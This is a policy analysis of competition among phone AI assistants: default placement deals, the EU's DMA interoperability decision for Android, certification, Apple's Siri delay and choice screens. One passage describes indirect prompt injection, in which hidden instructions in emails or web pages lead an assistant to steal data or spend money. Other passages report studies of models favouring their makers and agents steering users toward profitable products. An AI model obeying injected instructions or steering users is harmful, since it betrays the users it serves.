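Gemini leads on installs and monthly users, but ChatGPT handles more than ten times as many requests. A company can therefore report strong user growth just because more phones ship with its assistant assigned to a button. Similarly, Samsung's finding that most people rely on several AI agents doesn't show which one they use most.

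The court record includes a direct comparison of requests. Google estimated these daily totals as of 28 March 2025:

| Assistant | Daily requests | Main ways of reaching people |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Its own app and website, and Apple devices since December 2024 |
| Meta AI | More than 200 million | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
| Gemini | 140 million | Android phones, its own app and website |
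| Grok | 75 million | The social network X |
| DeepSeek | 50 million | Its own app and website |
| Perplexity | 30 million | Its own app and website |

### The case that first place matters less

ChatGPT received more than eight times as many requests as Gemini, although Google owns Android. ChatGPT already had over 100 million daily users at the end of 2024, when Apple had just begun adding it to its devices. People had heard of ChatGPT and looked for it, which few people ever did with a search engine other than Google.

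DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, grew even faster. Tens of millions of people downloaded it soon after its release in December 2024. By March 2025 it received more than a third as many requests as Gemini, even though users had to install it themselves.

There are also signs that chatbots can draw people away from a default that Google already holds. Google pays Apple to be Safari's default search engine, an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had recently fallen for the first time in 22 years, and he thought AI chatbots were the likely reason. People could switch to a chatbot by opening another app, without changing Safari's default.

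Microsoft's Copilot is a useful test of what placement is worth because it had strong placement and partly the same technology as ChatGPT, through models licensed from OpenAI. Microsoft built it into its Edge browser and Bing search engine and gave it a key on Windows keyboards. Yet OpenAI calculated that in December 2024 ChatGPT had about 85% of the American market, Gemini 7% and Anthropic's Claude 3%, which left about 5% for Copilot and Perplexity together.

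Copilot's small share suggests that good placement can't make up for a product people don't seek out. But OpenAI was measuring its own market, and Copilot's share might have been even smaller without Microsoft's help. Someone at a computer can also easily open ChatGPT in a browser tab, unlike someone who is driving and has to use their voice.

All these figures are old for such a fast-moving market. In March 2025 the Samsung contract was less than three months old, and most Galaxy owners still had phones from before it. The figures show that an assistant could become popular without being a phone default, but they were collected too early to measure what Google was buying from Samsung.

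Comparing how much Gemini's use has grown since then on Galaxy phones and on iPhones, where people have to download it, would test the button's value better than looking at any overall growth, which could also come from improvements in Google's models. Both groups get the improved models, but only Galaxy owners get Gemini behind a button.

### The case that it still matters

Google agreed to pay Samsung every month for Gemini's position on its phones, even though Gemini was not yet earning advertising revenue. This is evidence that the position has value, because Google knows more than any outsider about how people use assistants on Android. But Google may have misjudged that value, or it may have been protecting search more than promoting Gemini.

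Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, points out that a button or wake word selects an assistant before the user can compare it with others. Someone might notice poor search results and try another site, but a person who asks for a timer and gets one has no reason to wonder whether another assistant would have done it better. Srinivasan considers choice screens confusing and would let manufacturers set a default as long as users can easily reassign the button.

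Scott Morton argues that the market could tip towards Google, meaning its lead could grow until rivals have no realistic chance of catching up. People usually carry one phone, so rivals need access to it. If Gemini gets more use because of its position, Google can learn from those requests, improve the product and attract more users. This cycle was a large part of why defaults mattered so much in search, where about half of American queries went through defaults covered by Google's contracts.

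People who carry one phone can still use several assistants on it, and many evidently do. Scott Morton answers that an ordinary app can't do what Gemini can, such as read what is on the screen or act inside other apps. This is persuasive for tasks on the phone itself, but much less so for drafting a letter or explaining a maths problem, which ChatGPT can do perfectly well when opened from its icon.

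First place therefore probably matters most for short, practical requests and least for long conversations. That could change as assistants take on more tasks. OpenAI's Nick Turley told the court that the company wanted ChatGPT to become a "super assistant" that could, for example, find options and complete the purchase when someone asks it to buy shoes. If people start making such requests by holding down a button, the company whose assistant the button opens will have the first chance at the sale.

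## Why did the EU order equal access for rival assistants and not a choice screen?

The European Commission ordered equal access because Article 6(7) of the DMA already required it for Android, whereas Google would have to show a choice of assistants only if the Commission designated Gemini. The Commission also thinks rivals can't compete with Gemini until their assistants can do the same things on a phone.

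The EU's decision of 16 July 2026 should make rival assistants much more useful to people who install them, but it does nothing to make anyone else aware of them.

### What Article 6(7) requires

Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must, free of charge, give other companies "effective interoperability" with the hardware and software features that its own services use. The duty covers features that the gatekeeper controls through a designated operating system or virtual assistant. The Commission has designated Android, so Google has to share the Android features that Gemini uses, even though the Commission has not designated Gemini.

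The one exception is that gatekeepers may protect the integrity of their systems with "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" that they can justify.

The article doesn't list features or set deadlines, so the Commission added these details through specification proceedings, which spell out how a gatekeeper must comply with an existing duty. It opened the proceedings on 27 January 2026, published draft measures in April and had six months to reach a decision. The outcome binds Google, but the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that such proceedings don't examine whether a company has broken the law and can't lead to fines.

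The Commission couldn't have used the procedure to order a choice screen for assistants, because the procedure only clarifies existing duties. The Commission doesn't mention such a screen in its questions and answers on the decision, so it's unclear whether it would have ordered one if it could.

### The 11 features

The European Commission sorts the features an assistant needs into four groups: a way for people to open it, information about what they are doing, the ability to act for them, and enough computing resources to do all this quickly.

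| Group | Features that Google must open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press of the home button or navigation handle; wake words | Someone who is cooking calls ChatGPT by name while the screen is off |
| Context | App data stored on the phone; context-aware suggestions; live input from the microphone, camera and screen | The assistant shows a flight number when the user's partner asks about it in a message |
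| Actions | Tasks inside other apps; screen automation; phone settings | The assistant orders everything on a shopping list from a supermarket's app |
| Resources | Google's on-device models; a rival's own on-device models; running in the background | The assistant summarises a document without an internet connection |

The context features would end one of Gemini's less visible advantages. Google's services find app data through AppSearch, an Android system that collects it in one place, so an assistant doesn't have to query each app. Scott Morton explains that only the app with the assistant role can use AppSearch. A rival therefore can't use it alongside Gemini.

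The decision gives rival assistants two ways to take actions in apps. An app's developer can let assistants perform a specific task, such as creating a note, through App Functions. An assistant can also use Computer Control, which opens an app in a separate virtual window and taps through it as a person would, while the user does something else.

Google must also make eight of its own apps available for such tasks: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. Without that access, a rival assistant might act in other companies' apps but be unable to find the user's next appointment in Calendar.

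The Side button on a Galaxy phone isn't on the list, so Samsung still decides what it opens at first.

If Google adds a new function to any of the 11 features, rivals must get it as soon as Google's own services do. The decision doesn't prescribe the technical method for providing access. Wolters Kluwer regards this as a weakness, because the April draft more often required Google to provide a programming interface, which outsiders can test. Under the looser wording, the Commission may have to compare how well assistants perform to find out whether a rival has the same access as Gemini.

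### A year's wait for a second wake word

Google has to open most of the features to rival assistants with Android 18, the next major version, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. The draft had set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for most of them.

Google has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Until then, someone who wants to call ChatGPT by name may have to give up "Hey Google". The Galaxy S26 already responds to the names of three assistants because Samsung arranged it independently.

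The delay matters because several wake words would make a default less important. A person could ask Gemini for directions and ChatGPT for help with a recipe without changing any settings. Scott Morton argues that this would make it easier to use several assistants and harder for Google to control a single default the way it did in search.

### Consent and certification

People will decide which assistants to install and which features each one can use. Google has to let them consent without cumbersome settings or unnecessary steps. Scott Morton considers this important because platform owners have used warnings and permission requests to discourage people from choosing alternatives. She cites Google's "unhelpful choice screens for search in the EU" as a recent example of a platform frustrating users' choices.

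Google can demand more than consent for five of the features:

- access to app data stored on the phone
- context-aware suggestions
- tasks inside other apps
- screen automation
- control of phone settings.

For these, Google may require an assistant to obtain a certificate showing that it meets standards for privacy, security and integrity. The conditions must be objective and the same for everyone, and Google can't add commercial ones. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May 2027, when it must also start accepting applications. Each application should take no more than four weeks.

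Google and independent organisations will certify assistants. But Wolters Kluwer points out that Google approves these organisations, can revoke certificates and chooses the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence that the assistant could cause serious and immediate harm.

Some of the criteria are vague. One is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google and the certifiers decide what is adequate, so a rival could have trouble proving that Google had applied this test unfairly. The five features are also the ones a rival most needs, since they let an assistant understand what someone is doing and act on it.

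The Commission was stricter with Apple in March 2025, when it specified how iPhones must work with other companies' devices, such as watches and headphones. It said that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over which companies benefit from Article 6(7). According to Wolters Kluwer, the most likely explanation for the change is that the Commission sees AI agents as riskier than connected devices.

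That would be a reasonable view, because a faulty assistant, unlike a faulty pair of headphones, could order goods or send emails in its owner's name. But the Commission could have assigned certification to a body that Google didn't choose.

The list of restricted features is also a little surprising because it leaves out live input from the microphone, camera and screen, which is at least as sensitive as control of the phone's settings. For live input, the Commission relies on Google applying the same consent rules to rivals as to itself.

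Outsiders will have a limited view of Google's progress. The draft would have required Google to supply publishable versions of all its reports, including monthly ones. The final decision requires this only for the last report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for more. Rivals may therefore not learn of a problem until Google has finished building the feature.

### A rival doesn't have to be the default

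Google can't make access to any of the features depend on whether an assistant holds a default role. Access to AppSearch currently does depend on this. The rule also addresses a problem for Home Assistant's users, who had to remove Gemini as the phone's assistant to keep voice control of their lights.

From August 2027, a user should be able to keep Gemini as the default and still let ChatGPT read app data and carry out tasks. The default would then determine which assistant responds when the user doesn't name one, but would no longer limit what the others can do.

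Manufacturers keep almost all their freedom. They can still preinstall apps, choose the default apps on new phones and, in the Commission's words, "monetise that promotional space". They can also customise Android as long as they don't impede interoperability. The Commission says this lets manufacturers differentiate their phones. It also fits the DMA, which places these duties on Google, not on manufacturers such as Samsung.

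Google can therefore keep paying Samsung to put Gemini behind the Side button. Equal access might even increase competition for that position. A manufacturer that replaced Gemini now would itself have to build many of the new assistant's connections to the phone, as Samsung did for Perplexity. If the replacement could use the same Android features as Gemini, the manufacturer would give up less by choosing it, but would still need a better offer than Google's.

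### The owner who never looks for an alternative

Suppose someone who already uses ChatGPT for work buys a Galaxy phone in Europe in autumn 2027. After installing the app and agreeing to the permissions, they can call it by name, have it read a message on the screen and ask it to book a taxi. ChatGPT couldn't do most of this on their previous phone.

The second owner has never thought about which assistant to use. The phone shows Gemini during setup, and the Side button opens it. This owner never installs a rival, so never gets a request to give one access to the new features. The phone works much as it did before the decision.

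A choice screen would reach the second owner, because it presents a choice that the owner would not have thought to look for. The Commission's decision depends on people finding an alternative themselves or on a manufacturer promoting one. BTW Media notes that rivals still have to integrate the features and persuade people to use them.

App developers could also limit what the first owner gets, because they choose which structured tasks to make available to assistants. If a taxi company offers none, ChatGPT would have to use screen automation instead, which it can do only if it has the certificate.

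### Why access might come first

A choice between assistants is of little use if only one of them can do what users ask. Someone might pick Perplexity from a list, ask it to reply to the message on the screen and find that it can't see the message. That person would probably go back to Gemini and might wrongly conclude that Perplexity was a worse assistant, not realizing that it had less access to the phone.

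Wolters Kluwer describes an assistant's work as a loop of opening, understanding, acting and computing. If a rival lacks access at any of these stages, people may have reason to prefer Gemini however good the rival's model is. On this view, if a choice screen were introduced before the decision takes effect, users' choices would mostly reflect Google's control of Android.

Scott Morton also argues that timing matters, because it is far easier to prevent a monopoly than to break one up. American and European authorities spent more than a decade on Google's conduct in search, largely without success. She was writing in July 2026 about the April draft, which would have opened most features seven months earlier than the final decision does.

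Access, in turn, has little value to a company that nobody has heard of. An invented example shows how the two measures depend on each other. Suppose 100 people buy phones that open Gemini, and 20 of them try a rival for tasks on the phone without a choice screen, compared with 50 with one. Of those who try the rival, 10% keep using it if it lacks access and 50% if it has equal access.

| People who keep using a rival | Without equal access | With equal access |
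|---|---|---|
| Without a choice screen | 2 | 10 |
| With a choice screen | 5 | 25 |

Here access alone leaves a rival with twice as many users as a choice screen alone, and the two together leave it with far more than either. But the ranking of access and a choice screen could easily change. If access raised the share who stayed to only 20%, a rival would have 4 users, fewer than the 5 from a choice screen alone.

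The case for starting with access is stronger for assistants than it would have been for search engines. Many people already have ChatGPT on their phones and know what it can do, so they don't need a choice screen to introduce it. A new European assistant would gain less from access alone, because it would still need some way to become known. Scott Morton expects the decision to encourage investment in companies that build such assistants, because they would no longer need a distribution deal to use Android's features.

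### Would rival assistants make phones less safe?

Google says that outside assistants already get safe access to Android because phone makers help vet them. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that the decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without this safeguard. Google has also warned that deeper access could make fraud and cyberattacks easier, according to Android Authority's *Google swears (again) that data-sharing rules will help scammers*.

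That route is open only to assistants that a manufacturer chooses to work with, as Samsung chose Perplexity.

Apple (2026) made a more detailed case in its response to the draft. One of its main concerns is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and an assistant obeys them as if they came from the user. This is only an irritation if the assistant just writes summaries, but an attacker could steal data or spend the user's money if the assistant can also read private messages and operate a shopping app.

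Apple also doubts that consent can protect people, arguing that they can't understand and manage lasting permissions for several interacting apps. In its view, the draft reduced the system's protection to little more than a consent screen.

The Commission replies that consent is only one of the safeguards. Google can require certification for the five restricted features, and EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity still apply. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of their data (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*).

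Apple had complained that the draft gave Google no way to exclude a company that behaved badly. The final decision answers that part of Apple's criticism by letting Google suspend a certified assistant. But Ribera's assurance seems too strong. A certificate can show that an assistant has good defences, but it can't guarantee that nobody will ever trick it. Google's Gemini runs the same kind of risk when it acts in other apps, which is a reason to test every assistant carefully.

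Apple suggested a different design, in which a trusted agent inside the operating system would receive requests from outside assistants, check them and carry them out. Outside assistants would not get direct access to people's data. This could well be safer, but the platform owner would control every task its rivals tried to perform.

*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, came closer to the final decision. It proposed basic access for every app and deep access only for apps certified under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The Commission also separated open features from restricted ones but gave Google much more control over the certificates.

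Tech Policy Press argues that more competition could help people protect themselves by letting them choose an assistant designed for privacy or for children. This answers the claim that access can only harm privacy, but more competition doesn't help someone who installs a badly secured assistant because it is free.

### Would Google stop improving Android?

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, told the Commission that the draft would let rivals benefit from Google's work without paying for it. It argued that Google would have less reason to develop new functions if it had to share each one immediately and for free. Apple made the same objection and added that on-device models cost billions of dollars to develop.

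The Commission replies that the decision covers only on-device models that are part of Android, come preinstalled and are already available to other companies. Google must let rivals use those models on equal terms but doesn't have to hand over the larger models behind Gemini. The Commission's questions and answers don't directly address Apple's complaint that the measures ignore intellectual property.

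Scott Morton expects the opposite effect on innovation, because companies will invest more in assistants if they know they can reach Android users. Both effects are plausible. Google would lose its head start on new features, but it would still want Android phones to be good enough to compete with iPhones. Nobody can measure the net effect before the features open in 2027.

ITIF also warned of higher costs for manufacturers and of shorter battery life if several assistants run in the background. On cost, the Commission says manufacturers won't have to add any hardware. The wake word measures apply only to phones that already have the necessary chip, and Google has to implement them itself.

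The Commission says rivals must follow the same transparent rules on background activity as Google's apps. Those rules could limit how much power each assistant uses, but three assistants listening and working at once may still use more power than one. Owners who notice the difference can remove an assistant.

### Does the law reach AI assistants at all?

ITIF objects that the Commission is using Android's designation to regulate a separate market that it hasn't designated. ITIF says competition among assistants is thriving and cites Perplexity's wake phrase on Samsung phones.

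The wording of Article 6(7) supports the Commission's position. It gives rights to "providers of services" in general and covers features of the designated operating system, whatever those providers use them for. Gemini's lack of a designation rules out a mandatory choice screen, but Android's features still fall under the Article 6(7) duty.

Perplexity's example also supports ITIF's argument less than it appears to. It shows that Samsung can open a phone to a rival if it wants to, which does little for an assistant that Samsung doesn't choose. Competition may also be weak for tasks that need access to the phone, even if it is strong among chatbots in general.

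Apple's narrower legal argument may be harder to dismiss. Apple argues that Article 6(7) covers only features that a gatekeeper's own services use, and only for purposes the gatekeeper pursues. The draft, by contrast, invited rivals to offer "innovative use cases" of their own. If a court agreed with Apple, Google might only have to let rivals use a feature in the ways Gemini does, not in new ways, which would be odd for a law meant to encourage competition.

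### Apple keeps its new Siri out of the EU

A company can meet the duty of equal access by offering a feature to no one. On 8 June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and said the new version would not be in that year's software for iPhones and iPads in the EU. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, Apple blames the regulation and says EU regulators rejected all its proposals for supporting other assistants safely.

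The new Siri is available on Macs in the EU. This fits Apple's explanation, since the Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS but not macOS. It also means the obstacle is the duty to give rivals access, not a ban on the assistant.

ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that the Commission blames Apple for the delay. Scott Morton rejects Apple's privacy argument, partly because users are asking for assistants that can read their emails. She also thinks Apple could lose customers if Android phones offer several capable assistants while iPhones offer none.

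She is more worried about Apple's agreement to base its new models on Google's Gemini, for which Apple reportedly pays about $1 billion a year. If the agreement also kept rivals off iPhones, Google's technology would have a privileged place on both main types of phone. The July decision covers only Android, so she wants a separate investigation.

In *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (2026), Schwuchow found some hope in a new sentence from Apple in October, in which the company said it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward. But in *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), published by mobiFlip in November, Schwuchow called the DMA a pretext, arguing that Apple could have launched Siri in the EU without certain features and probably hadn't finished the assistant.

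European iPhone owners are losing out for now. As of early November 2026, they still didn't have the new Siri, although mobiFlip described the outlook as "optimistic". *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it would arrive in spring 2027 at the earliest. Bloomberg also reported that Apple was deliberately using the new Siri's absence to put pressure on the EU.

Google could try the same tactic by keeping new Gemini functions out of the EU. But it has more to lose, because Gemini is already on European phones and Google pays manufacturers to promote it there.

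### Google goes to court

On 29 September 2026 Google confirmed that it had challenged both July decisions, on Android and on search data, at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google bases its case on privacy and security risks. Google also argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Sood makes clear that the "irreversible harm" in that headline concerns people's search queries, not assistants.

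The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. A Commission decision stays in force during a challenge unless the court suspends it, so Google still has to prepare its certification terms and build the features. The General Court took about four years to rule on the 2018 Google Android decision. At that pace, people would have used rival assistants with full access for about three years before the court decided whether the Commission had the power to require it.

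## Where does the comparison with search engines and browsers break down?

The comparison is weakest after someone has chosen an assistant. The assistant then picks sources, products and shops for its user, and it builds up memories that make it harder to leave. Both differences strengthen the case for offering a choice early. Most of the other differences affect which questions a choice screen should include. People's ability to use several assistants at once weakens the case most, but none of the six differences rules out a choice screen.

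### A name and a line of text

Google's choice screens show each service's name and a short description. These give people a fair idea of what they will get from a browser, since browsers mostly open the same web pages. An assistant can be good at one task and poor at another, so people learn much less about it from a short description.

People already choose assistants by task. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Only 7% used Claude as their main assistant, but among people who used AI for coding, 33% mainly used Claude, close to ChatGPT's 39%. Microsoft Copilot's share was roughly twice as high for work tasks as for personal ones.

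The best assistant also depends on who is using it. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with the older GPT-4o for imaginary users with different levels of expertise. On standard test questions, the older model tended to win for beginners and intermediate users. When the researchers rewrote the questions to suit those users, GPT-5.1 did much better. Other language models judged the answers, although people who checked their verdicts on the original questions mostly agreed. A ranking on a choice screen could therefore mislead many users.

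Trying an assistant once is also not enough to judge it, because its recommendations can change when the same question is repeated. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the generated answers that appear with some search results), asking each question three times from the Netherlands. On average, 18% of the products that ChatGPT named in two answers to the same question appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews.

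The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted different names for the same phone as different products. Still, ChatGPT's answers differed from one another about as much as they differed from those in AI Overviews. Companies also replace the models behind their assistants, so an accurate description of an assistant can soon be out of date.

All this favors well-known assistants. Nearly everyone in Zou's survey had heard of ChatGPT and Gemini, but fewer than half had heard of Perplexity. Among people who knew of Claude, 76% of users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of non-users. Part of that gap must come from people choosing an assistant they already trust. But trying an assistant may also raise trust in it, much as many people who tried Bing in the American search experiment found it better than they had expected.

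Search engines were also hard to judge from a list, and assistants are harder. That is a good reason to ask people again after they have used an assistant for a while, rather than to leave the choice to a manufacturer, which may choose based on who pays it.

### People who use several assistants

A choice screen for search engines gives one company the search box, but many people use more than one AI assistant. In Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), the shares of American adults who use each of seven chatbots add up to 116%. Only about half of adults use any chatbot, according to Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), so the average chatbot user must use more than two.

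*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users, found that people routinely keep two or three AI assistants. One of the people interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a software developer, uses ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Samsung's Gauss.

People can use an assistant without relying on it, though. Zou found that four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% had different main assistants for different tasks. Some of the others who had tried a second may have been comparing assistants before settling on one. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Claude users who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude. This is weak evidence that they were still looking for something better, since the comparison included only 45 people. If they were, some people will stop using several assistants once they find one they like.

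Default placement affects which AI assistants people use, even when they use several. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 73% of AI users with Android phones use Gemini, compared with 49% of those with iPhones, and attributes the gap mostly to default placement. Android owners may already like Google's services more than iPhone owners do, so the gap probably overstates the effect of placement.

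Someone who wants ChatGPT for letters and Claude for code can install both without a choice screen, and it would be a mistake to ask this person to choose one assistant for everything. But a long press of the Side button on a Galaxy phone opens only one app, so it is reasonable to ask the owner which one.

The assistant a user picks on a choice screen will matter less once phones can listen for several assistants' wake words at once, but it will matter just as much to people who don't call an assistant by name.

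### One choice that settles many others

A search engine traditionally ranks links and leaves people to pick one, whereas an assistant often picks for them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of someone asking which phone has the best camera. Google's AI Overview named the Oppo Find X9 Ultra, while ChatGPT's "pick" was the iPhone 17 Pro Max. ChatGPT expressed a preference in the first person in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

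ChatGPT and Gemini also show people different sources. For the same question, they had an average of 5.4% of their displayed websites in common, and in 77% of comparisons they had none. Random variation doesn't explain all of this difference, because repeating a question to the same assistant produced more overlap, 26% for ChatGPT and 30% for Gemini.

Some of that difference may come from business deals. OpenAI and Google both have agreements with Reddit, but OpenAI also has one with Axel Springer that lets ChatGPT use articles from Politico and Business Insider.

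Only 4% of people who use chatbots for news regularly click through to the original sources, The Decoder reports from the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. In the same group, 24% told the institute that a chatbot is the first place they go for most things.

The choice of assistant may also influence which brands people buy. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had favourite brands that they kept recommending, whoever was asking and however they phrased the question. This can be true even though ChatGPT's recommendations have been found to change from one request to the next, because an assistant could recommend a different laptop each time but always from the same brand.

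#### Assistants that favour their makers

Assistants can also be partial to the companies that make them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies with 206 negative news stories about those companies, to measure whether models were more lenient toward their own maker than toward the others.

The researchers found evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their own makers, but found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. On their scale, 0 means no partiality and 1 means that a model always defends its maker and always criticises everyone else. The models from xAI scored 0.15, a bias that a user would probably not notice in a single conversation.

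A Galaxy owner who switches from Gemini to ChatGPT to escape Google's influence could therefore end up with an assistant that favors its maker more, at least by this measure. Models also differ in how they answer political questions, and Finke and Casper cite research by Buyl and colleagues, who found that these differences partly reflect the ideology of the models' creators.

A company may not be able to remove a model's bias just by instructing it to be neutral. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used word association tests to see whether models linked good qualities with themselves and bad ones with a rival. After being told to be neutral, GPT-4o still favoured itself over Gemini, only slightly less than before. However, associating good words with a name is very different from recommending a company's products.

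### Would neutrality rules make the choice less important?

If assistants had to treat sources and sellers fairly, it would matter less which one a phone opens. Srinivasan proposes such rules for the United States under the name "assistant neutrality", based on the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission. They have four parts:

- Companies could not sign exclusive contracts for buttons and wake words, and users could easily reassign them.
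- Assistants would disclose the sources behind an answer, with links where feasible.
- Rival assistants could buy access to search indexes and important datasets on fair terms.
- Independent monitors would publish figures, such as how often answers name their sources.

The proposal sets no rules for how companies rank information or design their products, which makes it easier to enforce but limits what it can achieve. In the Dutch audit, ChatGPT and Gemini already showed at least one source with about 79% of their answers, but those sources gave only a partial picture. In tests of the version of ChatGPT's technology that OpenAI sells to developers, each search returned about 37 pages on average, and the answer cited about three.

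A list of sources also can't show whether a payment influenced a recommendation. The more an assistant does by itself, the harder it is to say what neutrality requires. For example, an assistant that books a taxi has to pick one company, whereas a search engine can list ten.

Some rules of this kind exist for search. The DMA forbids gatekeepers to rank their own products above similar ones from other companies. Publishers have asked the European Commission to amend that rule to cover AI services explicitly. In the UK, Google must rank ordinary search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, according to SCL's *CMA announces further action on Google search services in UK*. The CMA's January 2026 proposal also required Google to show that it treats businesses fairly in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, a version of Google Search that works like a chatbot (SCL's *CMA proposes package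 of measures to improve Google search services in UK*).

The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less. It adds that consumer law probably already prohibits agents from misleading or pressuring people in ways that harm them financially. Such behaviour is hard to detect because the user may see only the result.

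Srinivasan proposes neutrality partly to avoid choice screens. But even honest assistants would differ in the sources they use and the products they recommend, and neutrality rules wouldn't settle who should choose between them. The choice of assistant leads to so many other choices that this is among the best reasons to let the phone's owner make it.

### Handing over messages and the microphone

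A search engine collects what people search for. An assistant with full access to a phone can also read messages, view the screen and use the microphone, so choosing one means trusting its maker with much more.

More than 80% of the users in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies use their conversations with AI assistants, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant's maker trained its models on those conversations. Those who knew took more steps to protect themselves.

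Zou also asked people to choose between imaginary subscriptions, to find out how much they would pay for different kinds of protection:

| What people wanted to avoid | How much they would pay per month |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers reading their conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| The company training its models on their conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. These amounts come from hypothetical choices, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures. The ranking suggests that people would benefit more from learning on a choice screen whether employees can read their conversations than from reading praise of the assistant's intelligence.

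Evidence suggests that people use the chance to refuse when they are asked clearly about their data. The DMA requires gatekeepers to ask permission before combining personal data from different services. The Commission found that more than 45% of users refused at some gatekeepers, and as many as 90% in some cases. It also found that the design of the consent screens can strongly affect users' answers.

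That is a reason to keep the choice of assistant separate from the decision about what it can access. If choosing an assistant also gave it access to everything, people might accept permissions they would have refused separately. A phone could instead let the owner choose which assistant the button opens, then prompt for access to messages the first time the owner makes a request that needs it.

Apple, which has its own assistant to protect and doubts that consent screens work, objected that the Commission's April draft would let an assistant keep recording after it heard its wake word and would not let the operating system decide when to stop. In June, a director in the Commission's digital department rejected such privacy and security arguments and said safeguards were in place (Crofts (2026), in *Google, Apple need to preserve AI assistant choice, senior EU official says*).

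These risks would justify keeping insecure assistants off a choice screen, but not getting rid of the screen, because people whose phones open Gemini by default also have to trust a company, which someone else has chosen for them. Browsers handle passwords and bank accounts, and the EU still lets people choose one from a list.

### An assistant that remembers

Someone who switches search engines loses little, because the new one works almost as well on the first day. An assistant that has learned about a person's job, family and tastes is harder to replace, and replacing it gets harder the longer they use it.

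Suppose a rival assistant would be worth €12 more to someone over the next year than their current one. Each month with the current assistant adds memories that would take €1 worth of effort to rebuild. Switching is worthwhile during the first year of use, but after that, rebuilding the memories would take more effort than the better assistant is worth. If the person could transfer three quarters of the memories, switching would remain worthwhile for four years. The amounts are invented, but they show how an early choice can become permanent even if a better assistant comes along.

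*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that this effect will concentrate the market in the leading companies unless people can take their history with them. Switching assistants may also be emotionally difficult, since people tell them about their relationships and how they cope with problems. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 52% of the ChatGPT memories in its sample contained psychological information about the user, and 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it.

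But memory may be less useful than this suggests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers written with and without access to memories about them. They preferred the answer that used memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one that didn't in 41.9%. When the researchers pushed the models to personalise more, only 34.6% preferred the personalised answer. Memory helped with GPT and Claude but hurt with Gemini.

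The participants judged single answers, so the study may miss the convenience of not having to explain the same things every week. Still, it suggests that some people would lose less by switching than they fear.

#### Taking a chat history along

Companies that want to attract users have a reason to make switching easier. In March 2026, Google began letting users import memories and conversations from other assistants into Gemini. Sanglaji (2026) acknowledged in *Make the switch* that starting again with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Google was following Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories*. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports that Google left the EU out at first but extended the tools there within months.

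Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes two ways for users to bring their history to Gemini. They can paste a prompt from Gemini into their old assistant, which summarizes the information it has about them, and then paste the summary into Gemini. Or they can export their old conversations as a file of up to 5 GB and upload it, which may take up to a day. Google saves the imported conversations and may train its models on them. People who want to leave an assistant over privacy concerns may therefore end up with their history at two companies.

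The old assistant's summary may leave out something important. The file is more complete, but the new assistant still has to work out what matters in it.

Importing a chat history into a rival assistant also doesn't remove Google's main advantage, which is access to data from its other services. In some countries, Gemini can use a person's Gmail, Photos and search history with their permission. heise online's *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features* reports that Germans initially got only a memory of past conversations with Gemini, which is on by default. If the fuller version arrives in Germany, Gemini could have a great deal of information about a new user on the first day, while a rival would start with whatever that person imported.

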